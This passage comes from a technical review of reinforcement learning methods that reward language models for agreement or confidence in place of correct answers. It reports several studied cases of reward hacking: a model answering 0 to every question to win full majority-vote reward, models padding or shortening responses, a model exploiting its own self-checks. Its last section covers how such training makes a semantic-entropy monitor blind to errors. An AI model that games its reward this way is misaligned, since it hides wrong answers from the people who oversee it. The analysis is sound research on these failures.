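At 7 billion parameters, EMPO gained 18.0 points over the base model but only 3.3 over the five examples, while GRPO gained 7.7 over the examples. At 3 billion, neither method improved on the examples. At 14 billion, EMPO gained 7.4 points over the examples and came within a point of GRPO.

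Zhang and colleagues also relied on outside information to select the free-text questions. They kept only questions with a short reference answer, and used the length of a larger Llama model's responses to remove the hardest ones. EMPO training did not involve comparing rollouts with the reference answers, but the same selection would not be possible for a collection of questions without them.

EMPO didn't work on Llama base models, whose answers were so inconsistent that training failed to converge. Starting from Llama 3.2 instruct models, the mathematics averages were:

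| Model | Before training | GRPO with gold answers | EMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 9.6 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8 | 27.0 | 26.3 |

EMPO improved the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 5.5 points, 4.0 of which came from solving seven more problems on AIME and AMC. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's base models work better because their pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs written by an instruct model. If so, EMPO depends on earlier training that taught the model to answer questions.

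### Other rewards that need no answers

Several teams published similar methods within a few months of EMPO. Some compare answers, as EMPO does. Others use the probabilities the model assigns as it writes, so they can score a single rollout.

| Method | Reward for a rollout | First reported result |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 1 for the most common answer, 0 otherwise | AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) |
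| EMPO | n_k/G, the cluster's share | Five-benchmark average from 30.7 to 48.1 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) |
| Intuitor | Self-certainty averaged over tokens | MATH500 from 54.4 to 61.2 (Qwen2.5-3B) |
| EM-RL and RENT | Negative token entropy | EM-RL comparable to GRPO with gold answers (7B models) |
| EM-RL, sequence version | Σₜ log p_t(y_t) | As above |
| RLSC | Πₜ p_t(y_t), the response's probability | MATH500 from 51.4 to 72.6 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) |
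| CoVo | How consistently the reasoning favours its own final answer | MATH500 from 63.6 to 68.2 (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) |

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model produces 64 answers to each question, the most common one takes the place of the correct answer, and the trainer updates the model on 32 of the 64. The average score over AIME, AMC, MATH500 and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) rose from 31.1 to 54.9, although the GPQA score fell by 1.4 points. On MATH500, accuracy rose almost as fast as in training on the same questions with correct answers.

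Test-time training suits someone who has a fixed set of questions to answer, but the resulting score is not comparable with a score on unseen questions. TTRL raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH500 by 17.7 points when the model trained on those same 500 questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 4.0 points for the same model when TTRL used training questions from a separate collection.

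Intuitor uses the self-certainty measure of Kang and colleagues. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained it on 7,500 MATH questions and compared it with GRPO under the same settings:

| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| GRPO with gold answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| GRPO with the most common answer as the label | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
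| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

In this test, rewarding the most common answer worked almost as well as rewarding the gold answer. Rewarding self-certainty did slightly worse on mathematics but much better on programming, even though the training questions contained no programming. Zhao and colleagues attribute the programming gain to the longer reasoning that self-certainty encourages. Some of it may come from better-formed output, because when they trained a model directly on programming problems, it first learned to produce valid code and only later began to reason before writing it.

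EM-RL and RENT reward low token entropy. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained EM-RL on 35,000 mathematics and 25,000 programming prompts. It matched GRPO on most tasks and beat it on Minerva and AMC, though gains were smaller on Llama-3.1-8B. The reward formulas sum entropy or log-probability over the whole response, so longer responses usually earn lower rewards. He and colleagues list versions that divide by length, which removes this bias towards short responses. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop training, which requires gold answers if they measured accuracy on that set.

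RLSC, the method of Li and colleagues, increases the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to the response's own probability. It needed only 10 or 20 training steps on the AIME 2024 questions to improve the model. But Li and colleagues recommend adding a small constant, such as 0.1, to the weights, and this is far larger than the probability of a long response. A 500-token response with a typical token probability of 0.97, for example, has a total probability of about 2 in 10 million. The constant therefore gives nearly every response the same weight, so confidence hardly affects the update, and the improvement may have little to do with the formula that motivated the method.

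CoVo, from Zhang, Yao and colleagues, looks at the reasoning as well as the answer. It splits a rollout into steps and checks, after each one, which of the group's final answers the model would now find most probable. Consistency (Con) is the share of steps at which that is the rollout's own answer. Volatility (Vol) marks how late in the reasoning another answer was still ahead, as a fraction of the total number of steps. If m rollouts share an answer, their reward is

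(1/m) ‖Σᵢ Conᵢ × (cos Volᵢ, sin Volᵢ)‖

plus a bonus for exploring less likely steps. The sum is divided by m, so a larger cluster does not automatically earn more, and a single consistent rollout can outscore the majority. Volatility matters less than the name suggests. The length of a vector does not depend on its direction, so if all the rollouts in a cluster have the same volatility, the reward is their average consistency, whether the volatility is high or low.

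Zhang, Yao and colleagues also compared CoVo with other methods on models that had already learned to follow instructions:

| MATH500 | Before training | GRPO with gold answers | EMPO | TTRL | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 68.2 |

The methods differ by at most 0.8 points, or four problems. EMPO and TTRL gained less than two points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and so did GRPO. The choice of reward seems to matter much less than the choice of starting model.

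### How much of the gain is answer format

A base model has learned to continue text plausibly, not necessarily to answer correctly. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes a wrong answer and then explains why it is wrong, as a textbook might. A grader that checks only the first answer counts this as a failure of reasoning. A base model can also solve a problem but be marked wrong because it doesn't put the answer in the required box or keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

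Rewarding agreement can correct these faults without any explicit reward for format. Suppose two of seven rollouts give the same readable answer and five give none. If the clustering program puts each missing answer in its own cluster, each readable rollout gets a reward of 2/7 and each of the others gets 1/7. The advantages are +1.58 and −0.63, the same as GRPO would give if the readable answer were correct. Training therefore favours readable answers from the start. GRPO with gold answers has the same effect, which may help explain why the two methods score so similarly on base models.

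The starting scores suggest that format matters a great deal. Three teams tested the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on MATH problems:

| Study | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues (TTRL) | 46.7 | 83.4 | 36.7 |
| Li and colleagues (RLSC) | 51.4 | 72.6 | 21.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues (EMPO) | 64.8 | 78.0 | 13.2 |

The same model's starting scores differ by 18 points, and the largest gain is from the lowest score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained model "often fails to function properly" under their evaluation. In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored below the 1.5-billion-parameter model on OlympiadBench and Minerva.

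Zuo and colleagues' results by difficulty show a similar problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH500 problems and 36.3% on those of medium difficulty, so it probably lost marks on the easiest ones for reasons other than mathematics. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After TTRL, the average length fell to 624 tokens and accuracy on these problems rose to 71.2%.

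The multiple-choice results support the same conclusion. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, but Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model scored 15.9%. EMPO raised this to 28.8%, and about nine of those 13 points only bring the model up to chance. The base model also received a plainer prompt than the trained one on these tests, which makes the comparison less fair. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used the same prompt for both. However, Liu and colleagues obtained 38.2% from the same base model by giving it only the question. Measured from that score, EMPO's gain would be about 10 points instead of 17, though the benchmark versions and grading differ.

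Weak baselines are common in this literature. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that the papers had significantly underreported the untrained models' scores.

Training a model to be less certain can also produce a large gain. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH500 with a bonus for high entropy and no reward for correct answers. EMPO and EM-RL instead reward low entropy. Since the improvement appears whether training raises or lowers entropy, it can't be evidence that confidence is a good guide to correctness. Agarwal and colleagues note that training on high entropy alone eventually collapses, so the two directions are not equivalent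 in the long run.

Better formatting does not explain all of the gains. On AIME 2024, TTRL raised Qwen3-8B from 26.9% to 46.7% and DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, from 51.7% to 69.2%. Both models could already present an answer properly, although these gains were measured on the questions used for training. Memorisation of published test questions does not explain all of the gains either. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on text that the researchers had cleared of test material. About ten steps of entropy minimisation on a single unlabelled prompt still improved the model's mathematics, logic and programming.

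A format-only control would measure the effect directly by rewarding any rollout that ends with a readable boxed answer, whatever the answer is, on the same questions and for the same number of steps as EMPO. The difference between the two trained models would estimate the contribution of agreement better than EMPO's gain over an untrained base model.

### What the pass@k curves show

Zhang and colleagues ran pass@k tests on Minerva and OMNI, another mathematics benchmark. Both EMPO and GRPO beat the base model when k, the number of attempts, was up to about 16 or 32. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base model caught up and sometimes overtook them.

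We would expect this if training makes existing solutions more common. Suppose the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, which gives it a pass@64 of 96%. Training that raises pass@1 to 80% barely changes pass@64. On a different problem, the correct answer might be in the minority, and training might reduce its probability to zero. The trained model would then never find an answer that the base model would still find within 64 attempts. With enough problems of this kind, the base model would score higher at large k.

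Zhang and colleagues conclude that EMPO mainly helps the model select reasoning it learned in pretraining. The curves support this, but we can't tell from them whether the model's reasoning improved or only its formatting. If a base model boxes its answer only half the time, 64 attempts will almost certainly include some boxed answers, so a formatting problem would also disappear at large k. The curves also converge with GRPO, so this weakness is not specific to rewarding agreement.

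### Why agreement might indicate correctness

All these methods assume that answers the model gives consistently or confidently are more likely to be right. This is a reasonable assumption in mathematics because a problem usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones. Sound derivations therefore reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers, so the correct answer can get the most votes without a majority.

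The idea has two older sources. One is entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio applied in 2004 to classifiers that learn partly from unlabelled data. A paper by He and colleagues traces it to low-density separation, the principle that if examples of the same class lie close together, the boundary between classes should run through regions with few examples. Examples near the boundary get uncertain predictions, so making predictions more confident moves the boundary away from dense regions. A later method, Tent, used entropy minimisation to adapt image classifiers to new data without labels.

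Entropy minimisation may work for reasons other than the accuracy of confident predictions. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers removed every image that a classifier had initially labelled correctly, then used entropy minimisation to adapt the classifier to the rest. Accuracy still rose by 10.5%, compared with 12.4% when they kept all the images. Adaptation had improved the classifier's internal representation even though its initial predictions on the remaining images were all wrong. The experiment did not test whether language models benefit in the same way.

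The other source is self-consistency, which means sampling several lines of reasoning and keeping the most common final answer. Researchers first used it to choose answers from trained models. In 2022, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own most common answers, and TTRL later rewarded answers that matched the most common one. TTRL repeats the vote as the model is updated, so the majority answers can become more accurate during training. On AMC, the average accuracy of single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority vote before training. Some of that difference may again come from formatting, since unreadable answers also weaken the initial vote.

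The evidence that semantic entropy detects errors, which shows that models tend to be right on questions where their answers disagree less, only partly supports using it in training. EMPO relies on a different claim, that the more common answer to a given question is more likely to be right. A measure can rank questions well even if the answer it favors is wrong for many of them. In Kang and colleagues' mathematics tests, selecting answers by self-certainty was less accurate than taking a majority vote, which fits Intuitor's slightly lower mathematics scores.

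Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy on the training questions rose as semantic entropy fell. This fits the premise, but both trends would also appear if the model were learning to give readable answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex problems the majority can reflect a systematic error, and that a vote discards the rest of the answer distribution. EMPO keeps the cluster shares, but it can still make a correct minority answer less likely, as the 4–3–1 example shows.

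*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when such labels are reliable. Agarwal and colleagues found that minimising entropy brought no improvement on a task about individual people's values, where a confident answer is not more likely to be right. In mathematics, *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found gains within ten steps, but also found that lowering entropy beyond a certain point could harm reasoning.

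## How rewarding agreement reinforces confident wrong answers

Rewarding agreement strengthens whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. He et al. call this process sharpening. They proved a theorem about the outcome of sharpening on a single question, then trained models with several agreement and confidence rewards until most of the models collapsed. The theorem explains how a model becomes certain of an answer it already favoured, but not the worst collapses, in which a model gives the same answer to unrelated questions.

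### One full update

The theorem concerns the majority-vote reward. Each update maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the policy before the update, so a large β means small changes. If training ran until it reached the best policy for that reward, it would multiply the probability of each majority rollout by e^(1/β), then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. A majority answer with share p would move to

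p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each update multiplies the answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1 the factor is 2.72, and an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three updates. The formula doesn't include the gold answer, so a wrong answer's odds grow as fast as a right one's.

The growth continues because change is measured from the latest policy at each update. A penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the starting policy would hold the same answer at 64%, but the penalties used in practice are far too weak to do this. At β = 0.005, the value He and colleagues tested, the factor is e^200, which allows almost complete agreement in a single full update. Their penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

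EMPO shifts probability toward the most common answer more slowly than majority voting does, because it rewards each answer in proportion to its share. If two answers have shares of 50% and 37.5%, one full update with β = 1 multiplies the ratio between them by 1.13, compared with 2.72 for a majority vote. EMPO's lower entropy threshold could stop the growth before agreement is complete, but a wrong answer that reaches 83% has already doubled its share. The threshold therefore limits the model's confidence in a wrong answer but doesn't prevent that answer from becoming dominant.

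For most other rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof. They leave self-certainty for separate analysis because it can be higher for a less probable response than for a more probable one.

### What the proof shows about partial updates

Each gradient step in real training moves the model only part of the way to p*. The theorem in the main text assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. Under these assumptions, the share converges to 1, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step.

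A steady rise is not enough for that conclusion. The share could go from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each increase half the last, and never exceed 0.6.

The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction η_min of the distance from p to p*. Let ε = 1 − p be the gap and α = e^(1/β). An update that covers a fraction η of the distance leaves a gap of

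ε′ = ε[1 − η(α − 1)(1 − ε)/(α − (α − 1)ε)]

One inequality in the proof is reversed. It bounds the bracket above by 1 − η_min(α − 1)/α, but when η = η_min the bracket exceeds this value for any ε > 0. The proof is easy to repair because the term that multiplies η grows as the gap shrinks, so it never falls below its starting value. This keeps the bracket below a fixed number less than 1, so the gap still shrinks geometrically to zero.

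The stated rate is correct only for full updates. As p approaches 1, the bracketed factor approaches 1 − η(α − 1)/α, which equals e^(−1/β) only when η = 1. When β = 1 and p is near 1, each full update removes about 63% of the remaining gap between p and 1. An update that covers a tenth of the distance (η = 0.1) removes about 6%, and raising an answer's probability from 40% to 93% takes about 40 such updates.

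He and colleagues tested the prediction by training on four MATH problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. Each problem's majority answer started with 7 to 15% of the rollouts, gained share at each of the first ten steps, and reached 98.5 to 99.8% after 50 steps. This supports the theorem under favourable conditions, but ordinary training uses far fewer rollouts and thousands of questions.

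### When the majority answer changes

The other assumption, that the majority answer stays fixed, holds for full updates with a perfectly accurate vote, because every other answer shrinks by the same factor and none can overtake the leading one. With partial updates, another answer can overtake the leading answer even while the leading answer's share rises. For example, the leading answer could rise from 40% to 45% while another rises from 35% to 50%. A rising share guarantees that an answer stays ahead only if it already has more than half of the probability.

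A majority vote over a small group of rollouts can also pick an answer that isn't the model's most likely one. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the second answer wins a majority in 26% of groups of eight rollouts and ties in another 26%. With 1,024 rollouts, it wins less than once in a thousand votes. Training makes an answer more likely each time it wins, so chance can decide which of two almost equally likely answers the model becomes certain of.

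Training on one question also affects the answers to others, because all the answers depend on the same parameters. A question's majority answer can therefore change during training, as one of He and colleagues' own results shows. Before training, the majority answer among 1,024 rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of a set of contest questions. After majority-vote training on those questions, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. If each question had kept its initial majority, accuracy would have ended near 50.8%. He and colleagues call the benchmark AIME 2024, but Zuo and colleagues reported only 40.2% on AIME 2024 with the same model and method, so the label may be a mistake.

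Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes question by question in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their flip rate is the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. Usually, this rate was high early in training, then fell as the votes settled, and test accuracy visibly dropped only after that. In a separate analysis of the MATH500 problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up worse or stayed wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at first and almost none in the final third of training. Some decline was certain because they chose these problems by outcome, but the timing shows that a correct answer can disappear while overall accuracy still looks good.

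Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of the MATH500 problems as degraded for the Llama model and 0.2% as newly learned. For Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the problems, the figures are 0.8% and 0.4%. The Llama figures are hard to reconcile with that model's average accuracy, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Even if accuracy on the degraded problems had barely fallen, the rest would have had to gain 18 points on average. The degraded category may include many small declines, so it is not a count of answers that went from right to wrong.

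Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, intervenes while the votes are still changing, in three ways:

1. It reduces the weight of a question's loss when its majority answer has flipped often in recent steps.
2. On the same questions, it gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes.
3. It randomly skips updates on questions where the answers once competed and now mostly agree.

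The second change protects a correct answer with 30% of the votes but not one with 20%. The third does not distinguish questions where the model has settled on a wrong answer from those where it has settled on the right one. When a question's answers never competed, the model may also be repeating a misconception, and TTRL-Guard only slightly reduces the weight of such questions. SCOPE, which is compared below, weights votes by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps.

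| Average over four benchmarks | Before training | Majority vote (TTRL) | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard improved on plain voting for all three models, but it clearly beat SCOPE only on Qwen2.5-7B. Two thirds of its gain over plain voting on that model came from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, an increase of about two and a half problems out of 30.

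### Early gains and later collapse

For their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 *DAPO* questions in two separate runs. One run rewarded answers that matched the gold answer, and the other rewarded answers that matched the majority vote over eight rollouts. They tested both models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, with 32 answers per problem. At first, the majority-vote model did as well as the gold-answer model or better. Later, its reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell. The share of its rollouts that received the same reward a gold answer would have given also fell.

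They then varied the settings one at a time:

| Setting for majority-vote training | Result |
|---|---|
| 32 rollouts per question | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 rollouts | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 rollouts or fewer | Stable for one pass through the data, about 270 steps |
| 64 updates on each batch of rollouts instead of one | Collapse within 20 steps |
| Sampling temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 1.0 | Less stable votes |

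More rollouts make the model sharpen faster. They give a more accurate count of the model's answers, so its leading answer wins the vote more reliably and fewer groups reward a different one. Many updates on one batch are also harmful, because the later ones rely on votes from a policy that has already changed. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

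He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. Their evidence is strong for small base models trained on thousands of questions, but some of their other runs did not collapse in the time they observed. Training with self-certainty stayed stable regardless of the number of rollouts but brought little improvement. A version of Qwen-1.5B that DeepSeek had already trained on long reasoning traces also did not collapse.

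*No Free Lunch* (2025) attributes the early gains to learning the answer format, and the later decline to suppressing uncertain linking words that help the model reason. He and colleagues object that base models start with higher token entropy than their fine-tuned versions, yet collapse sooner. Entropy alone therefore doesn't predict which models will fail.

Early stopping would preserve the gains if the trainer knew when to stop. The reward can't be used to decide this because it keeps rising while accuracy falls. The flip rate can be measured without gold answers, but it falls whether the votes settle on right or wrong answers. A small labelled test set is more dependable. With 200 labelled questions and one answer to each, the standard error is about 3.5 points when accuracy is near 50%, so the test can detect a collapse but not a slow decline of a point or two. Early stopping also doesn't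 correct questions on which most votes already go to a wrong answer.

### Very short answers and endless repetition

Rewards based on token probabilities also fail in other ways, because a model can raise its confidence without changing its answer. He et al. compared five rewards on the same model, tuning each separately.

| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
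| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability of the sampled tokens | Repetition |
| Negative token entropy, averaged | Repetition |

The probability of a response shrinks with its length, so rewarding high probability favors short responses. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but creates an incentive to add predictable text. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average entropy of 0.3, and the model adds 800 tokens of a repeated phrase with an average entropy of 0.01. The overall average falls to about 0.07, although the solution is no better.

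Majority voting avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how the model writes its reasoning. The evidence on self-certainty conflicts. It was among the two most stable rewards in this comparison, but Rahman and colleagues found that it led to collapse in every setting they tried, after about 200 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics. The two teams used different models and questions, and neither tested which difference explains the conflicting results.

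To test whether rewarding confidence corrects mistakes, He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems for 100 passes, using average log-probability as the reward. After each pass, they checked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most likely token. In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more confident in it. In two runs it changed from wrong to right, and in one it changed from right to wrong.

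The outcome depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two runs that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the most confident rollout was usually right, and training moved the model towards it. In the run that got worse, the most confident rollout alternated between right and wrong. Training on a single problem therefore mostly amplified the model's existing tendencies, and it could correct a wrong answer only if the right answer was already the most confident one.

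### The same answer to every question

Rahman and colleagues tested majority voting on mathematics and science with several small Qwen and Llama models. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved without later collapsing. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

By step 846 of training, Qwen2.5-3B had learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question. All the rollouts therefore agreed, and each received the full reward. In one published example, the model was asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. It correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then answered 0. In another, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

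Zhang, Yao and colleagues had warned in 2025 that answering 0 to every mathematics problem would satisfy a majority vote. The theorem does not predict this outcome, because it implies that each question converges to its own initial majority answer, and 0 is unlikely to have been the most common answer to the sucrose question. More plausibly, 0 won votes on some questions, and because the parameters are shared, training on those questions made the model more likely to answer 0 on others, where 0 then began to win votes too. Once every rollout answers 0, GRPO makes no update, so the reward cannot undo the change.

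Several remedies are meant to make it harder for a model to earn reward by agreeing on a wrong answer. Co-Reward, described by He and colleagues, adds the results of two votes, one on the original question and one on a reworded version. This should reduce the reward for errors that depend on the wording. It does not protect against an answer of 0, which can win both votes, or against a misconception that persists when the question is reworded.

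CoVo, a method from Zhang, Yao and colleagues, rewards rollouts whose intermediate steps already favour their final answer. While some rollouts still answer 68.4 grams, those that reach 68.4 and then write 0 should score poorly. But CoVo compares only the final answers that appear in the group. If every rollout answers 0, CoVo has no other answer to compare, so it counts every step as consistent with 0. It can therefore help only while the rollouts still disagree.

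A third approach is to give less weight to questions on which the model's answers nearly all agree. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts the distinct answers in each group and reduces the update when there are very few (three or fewer with 32 rollouts). If another question in the batch has ten distinct answers, a question with three gets less than a thousandth of its normal weight. Like EMPO's lower threshold, this prevents complete agreement on any answer, right or wrong. Together with a new way of weighting votes, it gave Qwen2.5-7B an average on three benchmarks about two points higher than TTRL did.

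### Checks from outside the vote

None of these remedies adds independent evidence about the answer. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback becomes more open to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on such evidence. Tools can supply some of this evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes in every round of training, and uses tool checks to correct the consensus. Checking with a calculator would show that 0 grams of sucrose is wrong. However, if the model writes the checking program itself, the program can contain the same misconception.

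He et al. tested a check that takes less compute, in which the model judges its own solutions. They used arithmetic puzzles like those of Heckel et al., which are hard to solve but take only a few sums to check. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles, with a reward of 1 when the model judged its own solution correct.

The model first learned to exploit its own judgement. The reward's accuracy fell until about step 200, then recovered to above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Both models ended with higher accuracy than when rewarded for average log-probability. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% and rose to over 80%.

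These results show that self-checking can keep working longer than a confidence reward when checking is much easier than solving. They provide less evidence about questions where the same misunderstanding affects both solving and checking. The check was also fragile, since the smaller base model learned with only one of two verification prompts. A program could have checked these puzzles perfectly, so self-verification would be more useful on problems that no program can check, but its reliability is harder to establish on those problems.

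### Why small training sets avoid collapse

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 questions, running each for 600 steps of 32 questions. The runs with 32 and 128 questions did not collapse, but all the larger ones did. Repeating the three smallest sizes with three random seeds gave the same pattern.

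The model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest, so repetition did not cause the collapse. He et al. suggest that a small set makes the model overfit to particular questions without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512.

Groups whose answers all agree produce no update, which suggests an additional explanation. The 32-question run reached nearly complete agreement early, so the model may have barely trained for much of the run. A large set always contains questions that the model still answers inconsistently, and updates on those keep changing its answers to the rest. Researchers could test this explanation by continuing each run until it had made the same number of non-zero updates.

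Test-time training naturally uses small sets, which protect the model as a whole from collapse but do not protect every correct answer. Majority-vote training on 40 AMC problems did not collapse, and accuracy improved on those problems and on AIME 2024. But when Lin and colleagues trained on test sets as small as 30 problems, the correct answers to some problems still permanently lost the majority vote.

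### Training on reasoning before rewarding agreement

How long a model trains before collapsing depends heavily on its earlier training. In a comparison by He and colleagues, a Llama base model collapsed by step 40, and a version fine-tuned on worked examples collapsed later. Larger size did not delay collapse, as Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant sooner than its 3-billion-parameter counterpart.

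The timing of collapse may help predict how much a model gains from ordinary training with gold answers. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the point where the majority-vote reward matches the gold-answer reward for fewer than 1% of rollouts. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from training with gold answers. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, measuring this step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs. He et al. say the method needs no gold answers, but the gold-answer reward in their definition requires them.

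Rahman and colleagues tested whether better preparation could help a model that majority voting had failed to improve. They gave some versions of Llama-3.2-3B further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned each version on the same 43,500 mathematics questions, with either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions.

Under majority voting, only the versions trained on reasoning traces made substantial progress, and the one that also had extra pretraining did best. Meta's instruction-tuned version either did not improve or got worse. The version that had extra pretraining and was then trained on solutions alone also did not make substantial progress, so more mathematical text was not enough.

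According to the researchers, training on traces teaches the model to write reasoning that supports its answer. They call this property faithfulness and measured it using another language model as a judge. Before this training, Llama often reached correct answers through steps that did not justify them. It also gave more varied responses than Qwen, so that variety was not a sign that it would learn well.

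This preparation is the most promising of the remedies for weak models, but it needs labels. Rahman and colleagues kept only traces whose final answers were correct, and used gold answers to select the questions for reinforcement learning. Their standard run was 496 updates, and Qwen2.5-3B collapsed on science after about that many. If the models it helped were trained no longer than that, the preparation may have only delayed their collapse.

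### Whether semantic entropy still detects errors

Semantic entropy detects errors through disagreement between a model's answers, which these methods train the model to reduce. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 30%. The table applies the theorem to these probabilities over three full updates with β = 1.

| Full updates | Share of the leading wrong answer | Semantic entropy | Chance that eight rollouts all give it |
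|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.09 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 64% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.57 | 23% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.30 | 56% |

Before training, eight sampled answers would almost always include some disagreement, so a monitor could flag the question for a person to check. After three updates, all eight would more often than not be identical, and the monitor would have no disagreement to detect, even though training gave the model no new information about the correct answer. If training makes the samples agree on every question, whether they are right or wrong, semantic entropy is zero everywhere and its AUROC falls to 0.5, the same as guessing. The AUROC could fall below 0.5 if some correct answers keep a little disagreement, as Tan and colleagues found for self-consistent errors in models without this training.

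Yang, Xia and colleagues measured both agreement and accuracy while training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. The share of rollouts that gave the most common answer rose much faster when training used majority voting than when it used gold answers. This share soon reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. TTRL's reported accuracy was 22%, compared with 63% for training on the same questions with gold answers. If agreement was close to complete, most of the model's unanimous answers were wrong. The experiment shows the condition in which semantic entropy should fail as a detector, although it did not test this directly.

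Complete collapse is easy to notice, because anyone who reads a few answers will see that they are all 0. The period before collapse is more dangerous for oversight, because the model still gives plausible answers, its average accuracy may be higher than before training, and its remaining errors have become harder to distinguish from its correct answers.

A direct test would measure the AUROC of semantic entropy on held-out questions before and after training. It should also compare the model with one trained on gold answers to the same accuracy, because that training makes answers more consistent too. He et al. found that majority voting lowered token entropy faster than gold answers did. This suggests that majority voting would also reduce AUROC more, but token entropy also reflects wording.

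As a precaution, developers can keep a copy of the model from before training and measure semantic entropy on its answers instead. In the example above, the old copy's answers would still split 40–30–30, showing the uncertainty that training removed. This method would also flag questions that the new model has learned to answer correctly, so people would have more answers to check. It would miss any misconception that the original model already repeated every time.

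## Why wrong majority answers often do little harm at first

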